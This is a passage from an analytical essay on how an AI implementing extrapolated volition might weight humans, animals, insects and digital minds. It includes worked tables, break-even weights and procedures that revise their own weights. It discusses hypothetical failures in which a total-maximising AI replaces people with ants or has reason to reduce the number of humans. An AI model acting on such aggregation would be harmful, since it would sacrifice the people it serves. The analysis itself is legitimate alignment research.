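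Cederborg accepts that the result is no longer an AI that does what a group wants. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and likes being someone who does. Everyone else would like the AI to change him, all of them feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that follows the rule would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no version of humanity's CEV can include the rule. A defender of CEV could reply that most real people value autonomy, so their combined wishes would probably protect Dave too. But that protection would last only as long as enough people valued autonomy.

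The rule's effect depends on which preferences count as being about Steve. Cederborg says that many cases are unclear and that the rule is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If Steve is violent, his neighbours' wish to lock him up is a hostile preference about him, and he won't approve of it. They could say that they only want safe streets, but many other hostile wishes could be restated in the same way to get past the rule. The exception for well-being is also wide. It might let neighbours take away a woman's novels if they sincerely believed that the novels were ruining her life, though not if they only found them disgusting.

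The rule protects only the beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If hens are outside this base, nobody needs their approval to keep them in cages. The rule also doesn't clearly cover minds that don't exist yet, and the lesser punishment in Cederborg's thought experiment consists largely of creating new minds to suffer. Each being inside the base can veto certain preferences whatever its delegate's weight, so a hen with a weight of 0.01 could block a hostile wish just as a person could.

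A commenter on Cederborg's post would instead let people have themselves erased from others' memories, and forbid any outcome that puts someone where they don't consent to be. Cederborg replies that the fanatics think it wrong for any heretic to go unpunished, and would still think so after forgetting who the heretics were.

### Back to sums, and to real threats

Replacing bargaining with a weighted sum doesn't automatically protect anyone. In his 2025 post, Cederborg considers an AI that adds up everyone's utilities after variance normalisation, a method that favours people who want something rare. Suppose Bob wants exactly one future and considers all others equally worthless. With N options, his utilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so his preference for that future gets a weight of about √N. Someone who finds half the options good and half bad has a standard deviation of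 0.5, so their preference for a good option over a bad one gets a weight of only 2. If eight billion such people oppose Bob, their combined weight is 16 billion, and he outweighs them once N exceeds about 2.6 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence would have far more possible futures to choose from than that. Range normalisation would limit the weight of Bob's preference to 1.

One commenter on the 2025 post thinks all this is irrelevant for now, because the first very capable AIs are more likely to follow their developers' instructions than anyone's extrapolated wishes. Cederborg answers that CEV's supporters already expect a more limited AI to come first, and that whoever controls it may still have to choose a procedure for combining people's wishes, perhaps in a hurry.

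Work on compromise between value systems has run into the same difficulty without assuming a parliament. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a very good future could be likely even if few possible futures are very good, because people can aim for one, including through trade between groups with different values. But its summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that threats could waste much of the future's value or make the future worse than nothing if someone carries them out. It also warns that a majority could ban what a minority values most, which would rule out the trade.

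A designer can keep threats out of a simulated negotiation by choosing its fallback, but has much less control over the real negotiation about whether to run the procedure. As another commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post points out, governments with large armies will compare any proposal with what they could get by refusing to deal. A government that expects to do better by force than under the procedure's fallback and weights has little reason to let anyone run it.

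## The four schemes applied to the same populations

This example uses an imaginary world of 1,000 insects, 50 caged hens, 40 ordinary people and 5 zealots. Each group wants a different future, and its members rate that future 1 and the other three 0, so the AI only has to add up the weights of each future's supporters. The figures below are invented and describe a single member of each group.

| | Number | Stake | Welfare range | Intensity |
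|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Hens | 50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People | 40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Zealots | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

A being's stake here is the share of its own welfare range that it could gain or lose, and for a hen this decision affects nearly all of that range. Intensity is measured on a shared scale with an arbitrary unit. Multiplying each per-member figure by the number of members gives the group total.

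| Weights | Insects | Hens | People | Zealots | Winner | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 5 | Insects | 91% |
| Stake | 10 | 45 | 4 | 0.5 | Hens | 76% |
| Capacity | 2 | 15 | 40 | 5 | People | 65% |
| Intensity | 10 | 25 | 8 | 50 | Zealots | 54% |
| Capacity × stake | 0.02 | 13.5 | 4 | 0.5 | Hens | 75% |

Each scheme has a different winner. That winner always has more than half of the total weight, so it would still win if the other three groups all backed one alternative.

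### The figure behind each result

The per-head result depends only on numbers. The insects would keep their majority even if nine in ten of them died.

Stake weighting favours the hens because they have the most to lose, but this result is fragile. Used alone, stake weighting treats an insect's whole welfare range as equal to a person's. The insects would match the hens if each insect had 4.5% of its range at stake instead of 1%, and there is no obvious way to measure that difference.

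The capacity result depends on the insects' welfare range. The 0.002 figure is the published median for silkworms. If we use the 2023 mean for black soldier flies, 0.044, the insects' total rises from 2 to 44 and exceeds the people's. The hens would need a range above 0.8 to exceed the people's total, which is also inside the published interval for chickens.

Five zealots win under intensity weighting because each wants their preferred future 50 times as much as an ordinary person wants theirs. They would lose to the hens if their intensity fell from 10 to below 5. Intensity is also the easiest figure in the table to raise on purpose.

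Multiplying capacity by stake converts every stake into human units, giving stake weighting the common unit it needs. The hens then have the largest total again, and quite large errors would not change this. Raising the insects' welfare range to 0.073, the later mean for black soldier flies, gives them a total of only 0.73. The people would need more than a third of their welfare range at stake to overtake the hens.

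But the insects in this world outnumber ordinary people by only 25 to 1. On Earth the ratio is about sixty million to one.

### Counting the animals on Earth

The world has about 8.2 billion people, according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The United Nations' food agency counted 27.2 billion chickens in 2023, according to a comment on McKay and Shah's *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (2025).

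Wild fish are harder to count. Reducing Suffering's *One Trillion Fish* starts from an estimate that a catch of 77 million tons contained at least a trillion fish, or about 13,000 per ton. Applying that ratio to roughly a billion tonnes of fish in the ocean gives 13 trillion. The true number could be higher because the smallest fish may escape the nets.

The popular figure of ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects, repeated in Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species*, is probably too high. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines measurements from about 500 sites and estimates that there are 10¹⁹ arthropods of all kinds in the soil, give or take a factor of two. About 95% of those are mites and springtails, which are not insects. That leaves about 5 × 10¹⁷ insects and other soil arthropods, and the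 arthropods above ground add little.

Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, outnumber all of these. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019) puts their number at 4.4 × 10²⁰.

| | Number alive | Share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 1 part in 55 billion |
| Chickens | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 part in 17 billion |
| Wild fish | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1 part in 35 million |
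| Insects | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1% |
| Mites and springtails | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1% |
| Nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 97.8% |

Equal weighting therefore lets nematodes determine the outcome, if they are in the base at all. Duffy gives a median probability of 0.4%, and a mean of 6.8%, that one well-studied nematode species is sentient. Either figure is arguably high enough for Moret's rule, which admits every entity with a non-negligible chance of sentience.

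Capacity weights should raise humans' share of the total weight, since they discount small animals. The next table uses the medians from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* and, for comparison, each animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. Carp stand in for all fish and black soldier flies for all insects. The table omits mites, springtails and nematodes because they have no published welfare range.

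| | Median range | Share by range | Neuron ratio | Share by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.00013% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.00014% | 0.0024 | 0.003% |
| Wild fish | 0.089 | 0.02% | 0.00016 | 0.1% |
| Insects | 0.013 | 99.98% | 0.000004 | 99.5% |

Insects receive almost all the weight on both measures. On the first, chickens also receive more than humans, with a total equivalent to 9.0 billion humans.

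Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders and would object to the conclusion that three chickens are worth one person, because a welfare range doesn't measure the value of a life. That objection is fair when comparing lives, but a procedure that uses the figures as capacity weights would give three chickens the same total weight as one person.

### The break-even weight

How little would an animal have to count for humans to keep a majority? If every human has a weight of 1 and every animal in some group has a weight of w, humans outweigh the group when

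w < (number of humans) / (number of animals)

With 8 billion humans and 10¹⁹ insects, an insect must count for less than 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a human, or just under a billionth. The lower count of insects raises the threshold to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, about one part in sixty million. The table also includes the 230 billion shrimps that are alive on farms at any time, according to Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?*

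| | Break-even weight | Median range | Neuron ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.30 | 0.332 | 0.0024 |
| Farmed shrimps | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.000001 |
| Wild fish | 0.0006 | 0.089 | 0.00016 |
| Insects | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.013 | 0.000004 |
| Nematodes | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | none published | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

(The last neuron ratio assumes 302 neurons for a nematode and 86 billion for a human.)

The total weights of chickens and farmed shrimps are each close to that of humans, so minor choices decide whether they outweigh us. Humans outweigh the shrimps if the AI uses the median welfare range, but the shrimps outweigh humans by five to one if it uses the 2023 mean of 0.19. Fish outweigh humans if the AI weights by welfare range, but not if it weights by neuron count.

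Insects outweigh humans whether they are weighted by median welfare range or by neuron ratio. The median range is about 800,000 times the break-even weight and the neuron ratio about 240 times, so insects would still outweigh humans if both estimates were a hundred times smaller. Nematodes also outweigh humans by neuron count, by nearly 190 to 1.

Doubt about sentience is the most promising reason to put insects below the threshold. The published 5th percentile for flies is 0, and a designer who used that figure would give humans the majority of the weight. But Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance that these invertebrates are sentient below 1%. At 1%, insects still outweigh humans if the welfare range they would have if sentient is more than about 1.6 millionths of ours.

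Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its numbers, likelihood of sentience and degree of sentience. If there are 10¹⁹ insects and they are 10% likely to have a millionth of our sentience, they get about a hundred seats for each of ours. With the lower count they get about six, still a large majority.

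Weighting by stake can reduce the insects' influence only in decisions that hardly affect them. They get no weight in a choice between two national anthems, for example. But suppose a decision puts a tenth of every person's welfare range at stake. If we use the median welfare range for flies, the insects outweigh humanity when one insect in eight million has its whole range at stake. Any decision about farmland, forests or pesticides would probably affect more insects than that.

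Nobody has estimated how strongly an insect wants anything. The break-even under intensity weighting has the same form, so people would outweigh insects in total only if an insect's wish were less than one sixty-millionth as strong as a person's.

### Beings the AI could create

So far the populations have been fixed, but a superintelligence could also change who exists. Land, energy and matter are limited, so the resources each being needs would then matter as well as its weight. If the AI maximises a total that includes the beings it creates, it will favour whichever beings add the most to that total per unit of resources.

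*Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, a post that grew out of an online discussion of Moret's paper, puts the number of ants at 20 quadrillion, so under equal weights they outweigh humanity by a factor of a few million. Each ant also needs only about a ten-millionth of the resources a human needs, so an AI maximizing the total would gain by replacing one person with ten million contented ants. It would continue until perhaps a hundred humans remained as a breeding population, and would then replace the ants with something smaller.

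The ants' utilities in this example are already normalised to prevent utility monsters. Normalisation stops any individual from becoming one, but it makes the ants a utility monster when utility is measured per unit of resources.

The post then considers giving more weight to more complex nervous systems. A human has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) and an ant about 10⁸. If weight is the logarithm of that number, a human gets 14 and an ant 8, which barely reduces the ants' advantage. If weight is directly proportional to synapses, an ant gets a millionth of a human's weight. But an ant needs only a ten-millionth of the resources, so ants are still ten times as good a use of them.

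The welfare-range estimates have the same problem. A commenter on *What is a welfare range?* divides each species' median range by the calories one animal of that species eats in a day. Dividing each result by the human figure gives these ratios.

| | Calories a day | Welfare range per calorie (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bee | 0.033 | 4,900 |
| Shrimp | 0.83 | 84 |
| Crayfish | 4.9 | 18 |
| Salmon | 35 | 3.6 |
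| Chicken | 300 | 2.5 |
| Human | 2,250 | 1 |
| Pig | 2,450 | 0.5 |

Of the species compared here, only pigs have a worse ratio than humans. The ratios don't settle which beings an AI would create, because a being with a wide welfare range can feel great misery as well as great pleasure. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) accepts that we should bring about a population of ants rather than one of humans if the ants would enjoy more pleasure in total and all else were equal. But, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong recount, he doubts that all else is equal, because so many insects die young that their lives may contain more bad than good, and because humans who survive could eventually spread happy beings across the galaxy. He expects the best population in the long run to be either a much larger number of beings much smaller than humans or a much smaller number of much larger ones.

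The zero point also matters once populations can vary. If every being's scale runs from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, a new mind in near-constant agony might score 0.05, and creating it would raise the total. Zero must mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the being living it, so that adding a miserable life lowers the total.

Moret's rule blocks the ant example in a different way. Only beings that already exist have a say in who comes next, so a large ant population is worth creating only if the beings in the present base want one. This safeguard depends on the values of that base, which is 98% nematodes under equal weights. Extrapolated nematodes might be generous to humans, but nobody knows whether they would be.

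People are also already changing the base. McKay and Shah forecast that farms will hold about 476 billion black soldier flies and mealworms at any one time in 2033, with a 90% interval from 127 billion to 1.9 trillion. At a weight of 0.013 each, the midpoint equals about 6 billion humans. At 0.073, it equals about 35 billion, several times the weight of humanity. The companies farm these insects only to sell animal feed, but the effect on the weights would be the same if they were trying to influence the result.

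*Moral Value for Sentient Animals* concludes that only weighting animals in proportion to the resources each one needs removes the incentive to replace large animals with small ones. Body mass is a rough substitute for resource needs, and using it divides the weight far more evenly among the animals alive now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the live mass of all land arthropods at about a billion tonnes, and soil nematodes have a mass of about 0.3 billion tonnes. If the average person weighs 50 kilograms, humanity has a mass of 0.4 billion tonnes, which would give us about a quarter of the weight assigned to these three groups.

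The post admits that no moral principle supports this weighting and that its only merit is the result. A 600-kilogram cow would count for twelve people. The weighting also makes the AI indifferent between species rather than protective of them, so a small error in estimating what humans need would give the AI a reason to have fewer humans.

### Caps, blocks and slower totals

A designer who wants to keep the original weights could instead try to limit what large numbers can do.

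The simplest limit is a cap on individual weights. In the small world, capping intensity at 1 cuts the zealots' total from 50 to 5, and the hens win with 25. Caps work against zealots and utility monsters because their influence comes from large individual weights, but they have no effect on insects, whose individual weights are far below the cap.

A floor instead gives no weight to beings below a certain capacity. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* considers setting it at about a billion synapses, which would exclude nearly all insects but keep every mammal and bird. In the table of capacity weights, fish have 98.5% of the total once insects are removed. This floor would also exclude many of the smaller fish, but even if it excluded all of them, chickens would have 52% of the remaining weight and people 48%. Humans get a majority only if the floor is high enough to exclude chickens, at which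 point the designer might as well stipulate a human majority.

Giving each group a fixed block of the total weight would limit the weight of insects as well as the effect of copying. If each of the four groups in the small world gets a quarter of the total, they tie. How beings are divided into blocks matters at least as much as the size of the blocks. Six equal blocks for the groups in the population table would give humans a sixth. With 20 million insect species, one block per species would give humans less than one part in 20 million, even though it sounds just as fair.

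Giving each species a fixed block of weight also reverses the problem with ants, because a species' total weight is the same whether it has a hundred members or ten billion. An AI choosing future populations would have a reason to shrink every species until the survivors had all the resources they could enjoy, stopping only when extinction became a risk.

The AI could also choose a total between a fixed block and a full count, one that grows more slowly than the number of beings in a group. It could count a group of N beings as N to the power a, where a ranges from 0 (the same block for every group) to 1 (a full head count). At a = 0.5, the square root, humans' share under equal weights rises from one part in 55 billion to one part in about 270,000. Using the logarithm of N, which grows even more slowly, gives humans 11% and nematodes 23%.

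Flattening narrows the lead of the most numerous group, but it cannot put humans first by itself as long as a larger group always gets a larger total. It can change which group comes first when combined with capacity weights. Suppose each group's total is its welfare range times N to the power a. With the median for flies, humans outweigh insects only when a is below 0.24, slightly flatter than a fourth root. With the later mean of 0.073, a has to be below 0.15. A designer would have to choose the exponent to fit a very uncertain estimate, and would find it difficult to convince anyone that they hadn't chosen it to get the answer they wanted.

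Slower totals have two further costs:

- They reward splitting. Under the logarithm, nematodes count for 20.6 as one group and 40.7 as two equal groups, so whoever draws the boundaries can nearly double a group's influence.
- They make mass death look minor. If nine humans in ten died, humanity's total would fall only from 9.9 to 8.9. A last survivor would count for nothing at all, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

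The designer could address the second problem by using the slower totals only to divide influence and measuring welfare some other way. That would help with mass death but not with the boundaries.

### When the weights stop mattering

Large groups sometimes want the same thing, in which case any positive weights give the same result. Moret expects such agreement about the worst outcomes, because every sentient being can share the wish to escape unbearable suffering. Suppose two futures are alike except that one contains vast numbers of minds in agony. Unless some group wants the agony for its own sake, nobody gains from it, so the other future ranks higher under all four schemes.

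A compromise can also win without unanimity. If the small world has a fifth future that every being rates at c, that future wins when c is larger than the leading group's share of the total weight. The more evenly the weight is spread, the lower c can be. At c = 0.7, the compromise beats the people's future under capacity weights and the zealots' future under intensity weights, but loses under the other three sets of weights. At c = 0.92, it wins under all five.

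When groups disagree, the AI can check whether its uncertainty about a weight affects which option wins. If the same option wins at the lowest and highest plausible weights, it wins at every weight in between, because the gap between two options in a weighted sum changes linearly as one weight rises.

The world had about 5.4 billion laying hens in 2022, and for simplicity this example assumes that all of them are in cages. Moving a hen to a barn might raise her welfare by an eighth of her welfare range. The published interval for a chicken's range, relative to a human's, runs from 0.002 to 0.869. At the bottom of that interval, the hens' total gain equals a loss to every human of about one six-thousandth of their welfare range. If more expensive eggs reduce people's welfare by less than that, moving the hens to barns produces a net gain at any weight in the interval.

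The same check achieves little for insects because their interval starts at 0, so only options that involve no loss for humans can pass at both ends. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss Sebo's related hope that we can look for policies that benefit both humans and other animals, such as ending factory farming and developing AI cautiously. They suspect that this demands too little of humans if other animals' interests outweigh ours, since a city the size of London kills enormous numbers of insects every year just by existing. Nearly every group may want agony to end, but their interests still conflict when they need the same land.

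## Whether the procedure can choose its own weights

A designer who can't decide among the four schemes might hope to leave the choice to the AI. If the AI can work out what beings would want after long reflection, it could presumably work out what weights they would want too.

### The first vote needs voters

Baum argues that the procedure can't choose its own weights. A procedure for combining views can consider whose views to combine, and how, but its answer depends on how somebody set it up. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them, which was possible only because men already had it. Likewise, if an AI asks the extrapolation base how much a hen should count, it needs weights before it can combine the replies.

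Some engineers may like CEV because they would rather not make ethical decisions themselves. Baum replies that they have to make such decisions anyway, and that extrapolating wishes may therefore differ little from programming in an ethical theory. An AI that gives every copied mind a vote and an AI that maximises total welfare could both end up serving the copies.

Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose a starting point, and that leaving the decision to humanity is itself a decision. But he expects the first procedure to rewrite itself after determining what humanity would want instead. The programmers could extrapolate what people alive today would want and let a majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. A majority could also choose to give wiser people more weight, though he dislikes that idea. He objects to programmers defining wisdom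 themselves, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy".

The disagreement is therefore about how much the first weights matter once the procedure can revise them. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting points would lead to the same endpoint or to different ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind the second possibility as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. A being that has plenty of weight at every endpoint can accept that more easily.

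### Applying the verdict again and again

Suppose the base contains only humans and hens, and h is the hens' share of the total weight. After extrapolation, humans think the hens' share should be 20%, and hens think it should be 60%. In each round, the AI combines the two answers using the current weights and adopts the result. If it takes a weighted average, the new share is

h′ = 0.2(1 − h) + 0.6h = 0.2 + 0.4h

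The procedure could instead adopt the answer of whichever group has more than half the weight. The table shows the hens' share under both rules, starting from a humans-only base and from a hens-only base.

| Round | Average, humans only | Average, hens only | Majority, humans only | Majority, hens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 44% | 20% | 60% |
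| 3 | 31% | 38% | 20% | 60% |
| Endpoint | 33% | 33% | 20% | 60% |

With averaging, the starting weights stop mattering, because each round cuts the gap between the two starts to 40% of its previous size. With majority rule, each start leads to weights that are then chosen again in every later round. Neither the humans' nor the hens' preferences change across the four columns.

More generally, suppose humans would give hens a share a, and hens would give humans a share b. Averaging settles when a(1 − h) = bh, so

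h = a / (a + b)

The group that concedes more therefore ends up with less weight. If humans would give hens 1% and hens would give humans nothing, the hens eventually get all the weight. Even if they start with none, they have half after 69 rounds. If neither group would give the other any weight, h′ = h, and the procedure returns whatever split it started with.

Whether the starting weights matter depends on how far beings' views about fair weights go beyond wanting more for themselves, and on whether the rule lets a minority's views change the weights. Yudkowsky prefers to let a strong win rewrite the procedure. This makes reform faster, but it also moves CEV towards majority rule, under which the designers' first choice of weights has the most lasting effect.

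### Electorates that vote on themselves

Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, study voters who care only about outcomes. Each voter has a position on one or more issues and prefers whichever electorate would produce an outcome closer to that position. If there is a single issue and the outcome is always the median voter's position, no majority ever wants a different electorate. Moving the outcome to the right would be worse for the median voter and everyone to the left, who together make up at least half the electorate, and the same reasoning applies to a move to the left.

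Any starting electorate would vote to keep its own weights. Five landowners would keep their electorate of five, and a whole country would keep universal suffrage. Weights can therefore win a vote held under those same weights without being good.

With two issues, the process may never settle. In one example with two electorates of three voters, two voters in each are closer to the other electorate's outcome than to their own, so a majority of each votes to hand power to the other, and power passes back and forth. Lageschulte and Nishimura also construct an electorate of 27 in which a majority would give up their own votes, and everyone else's, to put a single voter in charge. This happens under any rule that follows unanimous wishes. But these voters look only one step ahead. Voters who cared enough about later rounds would rather merge the two electorates than keep swapping, and extrapolated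 beings would presumably look further ahead too.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, considers voters who care about sharing the spoils of power and making correct decisions. If they care only about the spoils, three members of an electorate of five vote to drop the other two, so that each gets a third instead of a fifth, and then two of those three drop the other. If they care only about correct decisions, nearly everyone gets a vote, because the majority of a large group is right more often than the majority of a small one.

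Between these extremes, several electorates can be stable at once. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time, and the spoils make up 60% of what voters care about. Then a dictatorship, a very small electorate and an electorate of 217 members are all stable. A large electorate ends up with 217 members, but a dictatorship does not expand.

Extrapolation may make this worse. In Gafni's model, the more reliable each voter is, the smaller the large stable electorate becomes, because its members need other people's judgement less. Extrapolation is supposed to make everyone better informed, so it could remove a selfish reason for keeping others in the vote. Beings who cared about fairness for its own sake could still keep them in, but the model doesn't include that motive.

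### Changes that protect themselves

Suppose a hundred people vote 51 to 49 to admit 150 digital minds, each with a full vote. Even if all hundred people came to regret it, the digital minds could outvote them 150 to 100 to keep their votes. The same can happen when a group already in the base gets more weight, since it can use the extra weight to vote against losing it.

Yudkowsky wants the first procedure to avoid such one-way steps, which is one reason he gives for beginning with humanity's combined wishes instead of carrying out each person's wishes separately. A collective procedure could result in a vote to let everyone go their own way, but separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for everyone. The same concern is one of his reasons for leaving other mammals out of the initial base.

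But exclusion can also be self-perpetuating, because beings outside the base can't vote to be admitted. Baum discusses posthumans, people so changed by technology that they are no longer quite human. A poll he cites found that most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If a humans-only procedure ruled out enhancement, posthumans would never exist, so no later round could give them a vote. Starting with a small base may therefore permanently close some options, even though it leaves others open.

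Being in the base doesn't always protect a group either. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A group can protect its place only if it has enough weight or enough allies. A designer could make new admissions expire unless the original members renewed them, so that mistakes could be reversed. But the newcomers' membership would then be provisional, and the voters deciding whether to renew it might gain from dropping them.

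### Weight for people who could refuse to cooperate

The Arbital commenter who invented Alice, Bob and Carol adds Dennis, who is old-fashioned and would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children and would count future generations. Some of these rules benefit their advocates, most obviously Carol's.

If the aim is to avoid a fight over the AI, the commenter suggests giving each individual enough influence to have no reason to defect. Suppose five companies could race to control the future. Each has a 10% chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. An owner who values control of the whole future at 1 expects 0.1 from racing. Under equal weights, she gets about one eight-billionth of the total weight. If value is proportional to weight, she needs 10% of the weight for cooperating to be worth as much as racing.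 The five owners would then have half the total weight, and everyone else would share the rest.

She might accept much less if she only wanted a long and comfortable life, because a superintelligence could make the world rich enough to give everyone one. The commenter grants this but adds that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and that those preferences compete for the same resources.

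Weighting by power rewards people for gaining power before the AI counts it. A company that doubled its chance of winning the race to build the AI could demand twice the weight. Weighting by power also gives nothing to hens or infants, who can't threaten to race. Equal weights are also easier for outsiders to check than a long list of negotiated shares.

Yudkowsky asks anyone who wants special treatment to propose a general policy that doesn't mention them by name. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to worry about their own mistakes, who ask what they would advise an atheist building the same AI. They can't expect the atheist to serve only Islam, so they would advise including everyone, and they should follow that advice themselves.

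"Weight people by their influence" passes the literal test because it names nobody. But neither the al-Qaeda programmers nor the atheist would recommend it if the other were ahead. This is a good argument against the rule for people who don't know who will build the AI first, but it gives an investor who already knows she is winning little reason to reject it.

### A veto for the contributors

The contributor check described on Arbital keeps equal weights for the main extrapolation, but lets the people behind the project veto its result. The AI then turns to a fallback that leaves out people's disregard for others. If they veto that too, the AI shuts down.

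The contributors' own weights in this check could depend on what each of them achieved, what each could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much each did relative to what they could have done. The last measure could give a poor donor who gave all her savings more weight than a billionaire who gave a little.

The AI also has to ignore two kinds of strategic thinking. It removes any concern about the veto from everyone's extrapolated wishes, because otherwise people might tone down their wishes to please the contributors, who would then have extra influence without using the veto. It also removes any hope of getting something better by rejecting the result from the contributors' judgement, so that they consider only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

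Someone who contributed nothing may think the check unfair. On Arbital, Alice demands that the AI include the part of her that would act against the contributors if she had the power. The reply is that the AI will try including it. If the result is bad enough for the contributors to reject, Alice can't complain that they acted without her consent, since she would have done the same to them. Another objection is that fairness requires the AI to run the fallback even if the contributors hate it. The reply is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret building.

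This argument is convincing against would-be slave owners, but less so against an ordinary outsider who never wanted power over anyone and whose future a few funders can still cancel. The defence then has to be that a veto is a much smaller power than control. In 2004 Yudkowsky would have let programmers stop the procedure but not steer it. He also thought they could reasonably make up to three attempts at a procedure, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The contributors also choose among three outcomes, which is about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), and even that little information could decide whether a good future happens at all.

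### Averaging the schemes

A designer who is unsure which scheme is right could average them. In the small world of 1,000 insects, 50 hens, 40 people and 5 zealots, the insects' weights under the four basic schemes add up to 1,000 + 10 + 2 + 10 = 1,022. The hens' weights add up to 135, the people's to 92 and the zealots' to 60.5. Averaging therefore gives the insects 78% of the weight, although only equal weighting puts them first.

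Equal weighting dominates because it assigns larger numbers. An insect's weight is 1 under equal weighting and at most 0.01 under the other schemes. About 2.2% credence in equal weighting would be enough for the insects to win if the designer divided the rest evenly among the other three schemes.

The units can also change the winner. The unit of intensity is arbitrary, so the designer could multiply every intensity by 100 without changing what anyone wants. The zealots would then win, with an average of 5,010.5 against the hens' 2,610.

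So the schemes themselves need normalising, and there is more than one way to do it.

| How the schemes are averaged | Insects | Hens | People | Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 78.0% | 10.3% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| An ordinary person counts as 1 in every scheme | 52.0% | 28.9% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Each scheme's weights add up to 100% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 20.9% | 15.8% |

Fixing an ordinary person's weight at 1 removes the problem with the units, but the insects still win. If each scheme distributes the same total, the hens win narrowly, and the insects would overtake them if the designer's credence in equal weighting rose to about 27%. Using equal totals is the most defensible of the three methods, because a scheme's influence depends on how likely the designer thinks it is to be right, not on the size of its numbers. But the designer still has to choose the credences, and Baum's argument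 applies to them too.

### Bargains, vetoes and guaranteed minimums

Delegates representing the weighting schemes could instead bargain, as delegates for moral theories do in the parliamentary model. If they used the Nash bargaining solution, the designer would not have to put the schemes' valuations on a common scale, but would still have to choose the fallback outcome that applies if the delegates fail to agree.

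Suppose the fallback is a lottery that gives a 25% chance to the future ranked highest under each of the four schemes. If each scheme's weights add up to 1, the lottery is worth 0.25 under every scheme. A compromise that every being rates at c is worth c under every scheme, so it beats the lottery under all four whenever c is above 0.25. That is far below the roughly 0.92 it needs to win under each scheme separately.

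The lottery can still give zealots leverage when it is held among weighting schemes, although it seems safer than it was among people because schemes have no wish to make each other suffer. Each scheme favours the wishes of particular beings. If the zealots' future would be terrible for everyone else, the lottery gives it a 25% chance, and a bargain between the schemes will include concessions to avoid it.

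Giving every being a veto over the outcome would probably lead to deadlock, but a veto could apply only to changes in the weights. Gafni proves that if every change to the voting rule needs unanimous consent, simple majority voting among an odd number of voters can keep itself in place, as can any weighted majority rule that never produces a tie. Such a veto would stop the 80% from disenfranchising the 20%. It would also preserve bad weights, because a single human could permanently block the inclusion of any hens in the base.

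A guaranteed minimum limits outcomes instead. The AI would consider only futures in which every being reaches some level on its own scale, and then use the weights to choose among them. In the small world, each group rates the other groups' futures at 0, so any minimum above 0 rules out all four groups' futures and leaves only the compromise, whatever the weights are. That is attractive if everyone rates the compromise at 0.7. If they rate it at 0.1, it seems a poor substitute for the people's future, which is worth 0.65 under capacity weights.

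Where resources are divisible, each being could get a guaranteed minimum share. But if each of the world's 5 × 10¹⁷ insects received a millionth of a person's minimum, insects would together receive about 61 times as much as humanity. There would again be an incentive to copy digital minds, because each copy would receive its own minimum.

Yudkowsky refuses to build a bill of rights into the first procedure because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He guesses that extrapolating humanity's wishes would produce such a bill, and until then he would rely on a last judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. But the groups most in need of a guaranteed minimum are the most likely to lose the first vote, and a judge who shares the majority's values may see nothing wrong. A designer could start with a few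 minimums and allow later rounds to remove one only if the beings it protects agree. Any that turned out to be mistakes would be hard to remove as long as anyone benefited from them.
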